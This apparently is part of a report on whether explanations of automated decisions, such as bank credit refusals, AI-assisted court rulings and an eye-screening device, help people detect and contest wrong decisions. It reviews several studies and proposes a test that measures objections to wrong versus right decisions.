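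All nine experts saw an attribution that described the model as a whole. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: an attribution, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules that gave the grounds for the refusal and the conditions for a different result.

| Explanation | Experts who assessed it | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could she use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
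|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution for the whole model | 9 | Generally no | Generally no |
| Attribution for her decision | 8 | Evenly divided | Clearly no |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Generally no |
| Pair of rules | 4 | No or unsure | Opinions varied |

The differences between methods are only suggestive because there were so few experts. The experts' own difficulty is more informative. One called an attribution chart "too difficult for me", and another said a plain written text would probably suit the average customer better.

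The experts gave much the same answers for the customer who had been wrongly refused as for the one who had not. Some said they would need the same information in either case. This makes sense for deciding what a letter should contain, because the bank does not know which of its refusals are wrong. But the experts' opinions cannot show whether a letter would help the right customer, the one wrongly refused, to object.

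One expert remarked that customers can contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation". This is largely true in law, and an uninformed objection can still work if it makes an employee check the original records. It helps less if the employee only reruns the model on the same data. An applicant who can identify an error, such as a false payment, makes it much harder for the employee to stop there.

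The experts' doubts about fairness suggest that something is missing from all four methods. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people also need to know why a system and its results are supposed to be acceptable. This would help them judge the decision and choose the right way to contest it. A recent migrant might learn from a counterfactual that she needed 22 more months at her address. She would need the bank's justification for the address rule to decide whether to complain to the bank about her record or to a regulator about the rule.

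### When an explanation makes people less likely to appeal

In November 2026, University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin announced the results of an experiment in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest received no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), the press release on the study, participants gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

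| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

People still leaned towards appealing when they had an explanation, but the drop of 0.8 to 0.9 points is large enough to matter if it carries over to real litigants.

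The drop in appeals could be a success, since people who understand why they lost may see that an appeal would fail and save themselves the expense. But the explanations could also be pacifying people who have good reason to appeal. The total number of appeals could fall in either case. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases and 200 of them have good grounds for appeal.

| | No explanation | Explanation that informs | Explanation that pacifies |
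|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 200 with good grounds | 120 | 160 | 80 |
| Appeals by the 800 without good grounds | 480 | 240 | 320 |
| Total appeals | 600 | 400 | 400 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a third. The first helps people tell good grounds for appeal from bad ones, so more people with good grounds appeal and fewer people with bad grounds do. The second makes everyone equally less likely to appeal, so 40 people who should have appealed accept wrong rulings.

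The Dublin results cannot show which of these happened, because they cover trust and intentions, and participants assessed only an imagined ruling. They do give some reason for concern, because the feeling of being treated with respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, and an explanation that does so has some value even if it changes nothing else. But a court can be just as respectful when its ruling is wrong. If explanations build trust mainly by making people feel respected, a courteous explanation with no useful content might reduce appeals almost as much as a good one.

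Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* warns that post-hoc explanations can create misplaced trust, and argues that they are too unreliable to justify overturning unfair decisions. It concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only where the model itself is interpretable. The warning is fair for appeals that depend on the model's reasoning, but the conclusion goes too far for factual mistakes, since an applicant can prove that she paid a bill however complex the bank's model is.

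### Explanations written to satisfy a rule

Organisations also have to be able to write explanations that people understand, and laws may do little to make them do so. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week attempt to draft a better rule. Two undergraduates did most of the work, one with a background in sociology and policy and the other in computer science. Each week the team revised the rule, tried to comply with it or get around it, and discussed the results. One tactic was to write a deliberately poor explanation that still met the rule's wording. The team produced many poor rules and poor explanations.

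The drafts improved with repeated feedback, and by the end the team was optimistic that even beginners could write a workable policy in about two months. The team concluded that drafters have to discuss what would count as evidence of compliance, and that studies with human readers are an important kind of evidence. A rule that requires such studies is harder to meet with a bad explanation than one that requires only "a clear explanation," which leaves the developer to decide what is clear.

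A larger follow-up was less encouraging. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) analysed the coursework of 194 graduate students, most of whom had experience in software or data science. The students had to explain a device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

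In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. Some versions were a single sentence, others had a detailed list of requirements, and some also gave a purpose, either to preserve people's dignity or to help people work with AI. Neither the detail nor the purpose made much difference, and students often claimed to have complied when they plainly had not. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they did not follow it. Their compliance improved on most requirements, but only 20% stated which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

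The policy required plain language at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old. Only four of the explanations for individual patients met that standard, and no student met it in both the patient's handout and the general guide to the device. Almost all the handouts in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye photograph, but nearly half did not say what the highlighting meant. One student printed a row of numbers showing the influence of each pixel along the top edge of the image. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations would probably make no sense to readers without expertise in machine learning, and enforcement did not improve this.

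Enforcement made students more likely to consider how people would use the device, especially in the general guides. Having to write about harms and how to report them seems to have forced some students to consider more than the model itself.

One of the better handouts told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, what that condition could do to their sight, and that they should urgently see an eye specialist. It was useful mainly because it told the patient what to do next. To question the result, a patient would also need information such as how often the device is wrong and how to get a second examination.

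The students were doing homework designed to take about eight hours, without access to patients or medical colleagues, so professional teams might do better. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on nurses and patients, so the 88% is an expert estimate of how many explanations would fail. That estimate is probably right about the row of pixel values, but some readers might have coped better with the other explanations than the researchers expected.

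### What a valid test would measure

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) gives the example of a doctor whose software reports an 87% chance that a spot on a lung scan is cancer. The software also gives her a heat map, but neither the percentage nor the map helps her answer when the patient asks why the computer thinks so. Ankolekar proposes that organisations ask whether patients can use an explanation, rather than whether one was provided. After the appointment, a patient should be able to say what the software recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, what its main limitations are, and what the alternatives are.

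Those are good questions for someone choosing a treatment. Someone who wants to contest a decision has to do more than repeat the explanation, because she could recite her score, the pass mark and every reason in the letter without noticing that one late payment was false. A valid test would therefore measure whether readers object when they should. It would use wrong decisions and right ones, and calculate

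benefit = share who object to wrong decisions − share who object to right decisions

In the invented court, the explanation that informs people scores 80% − 30%, or 50 points. The one that pacifies them scores 40% − 40%, or zero, the same score as giving no explanation. The test would need to record both shares as well as the difference, because a letter could score well even if many wrongly refused people did not object.

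Courtesy alone may change how people react, so the researchers should compare people who get the real letter with a group that gets no explanation and a third group that gets an equally polite letter of the same length with no usable reasons. Any advantage of the real letter over the empty one would then come from the information in it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who object to a wrong decision would take about 170 people per group by the usual statistical standards, far more than the 20 who typically test a medicine leaflet.

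The readers should resemble the people who will receive the letter, including those who read with difficulty, and should have whatever help real applicants can get. They should also have to name the entry they dispute, choose the evidence against it and find out where to send it. Somebody with access to the model would have to confirm beforehand that the letter was faithful to the model.

Even a good result would come from volunteers with nothing at stake, and evidence about real decisions is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose cases AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluators had mostly asked the systems' operators how much time they saved and whether they were satisfied.

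A bank's complaint records would not fill this gap, because people don't complain about errors they never notice, so auditors would have to look for the errors themselves. They could take 2,000 refusals at random, check the late payments with the companies that reported them, and see which applicants had objected. If 40 refusals depended on a false entry and only 6 of those applicants had disputed it, the letters would not have helped 34 of the 40 people who most needed them, even if everyone had found the letters clear.
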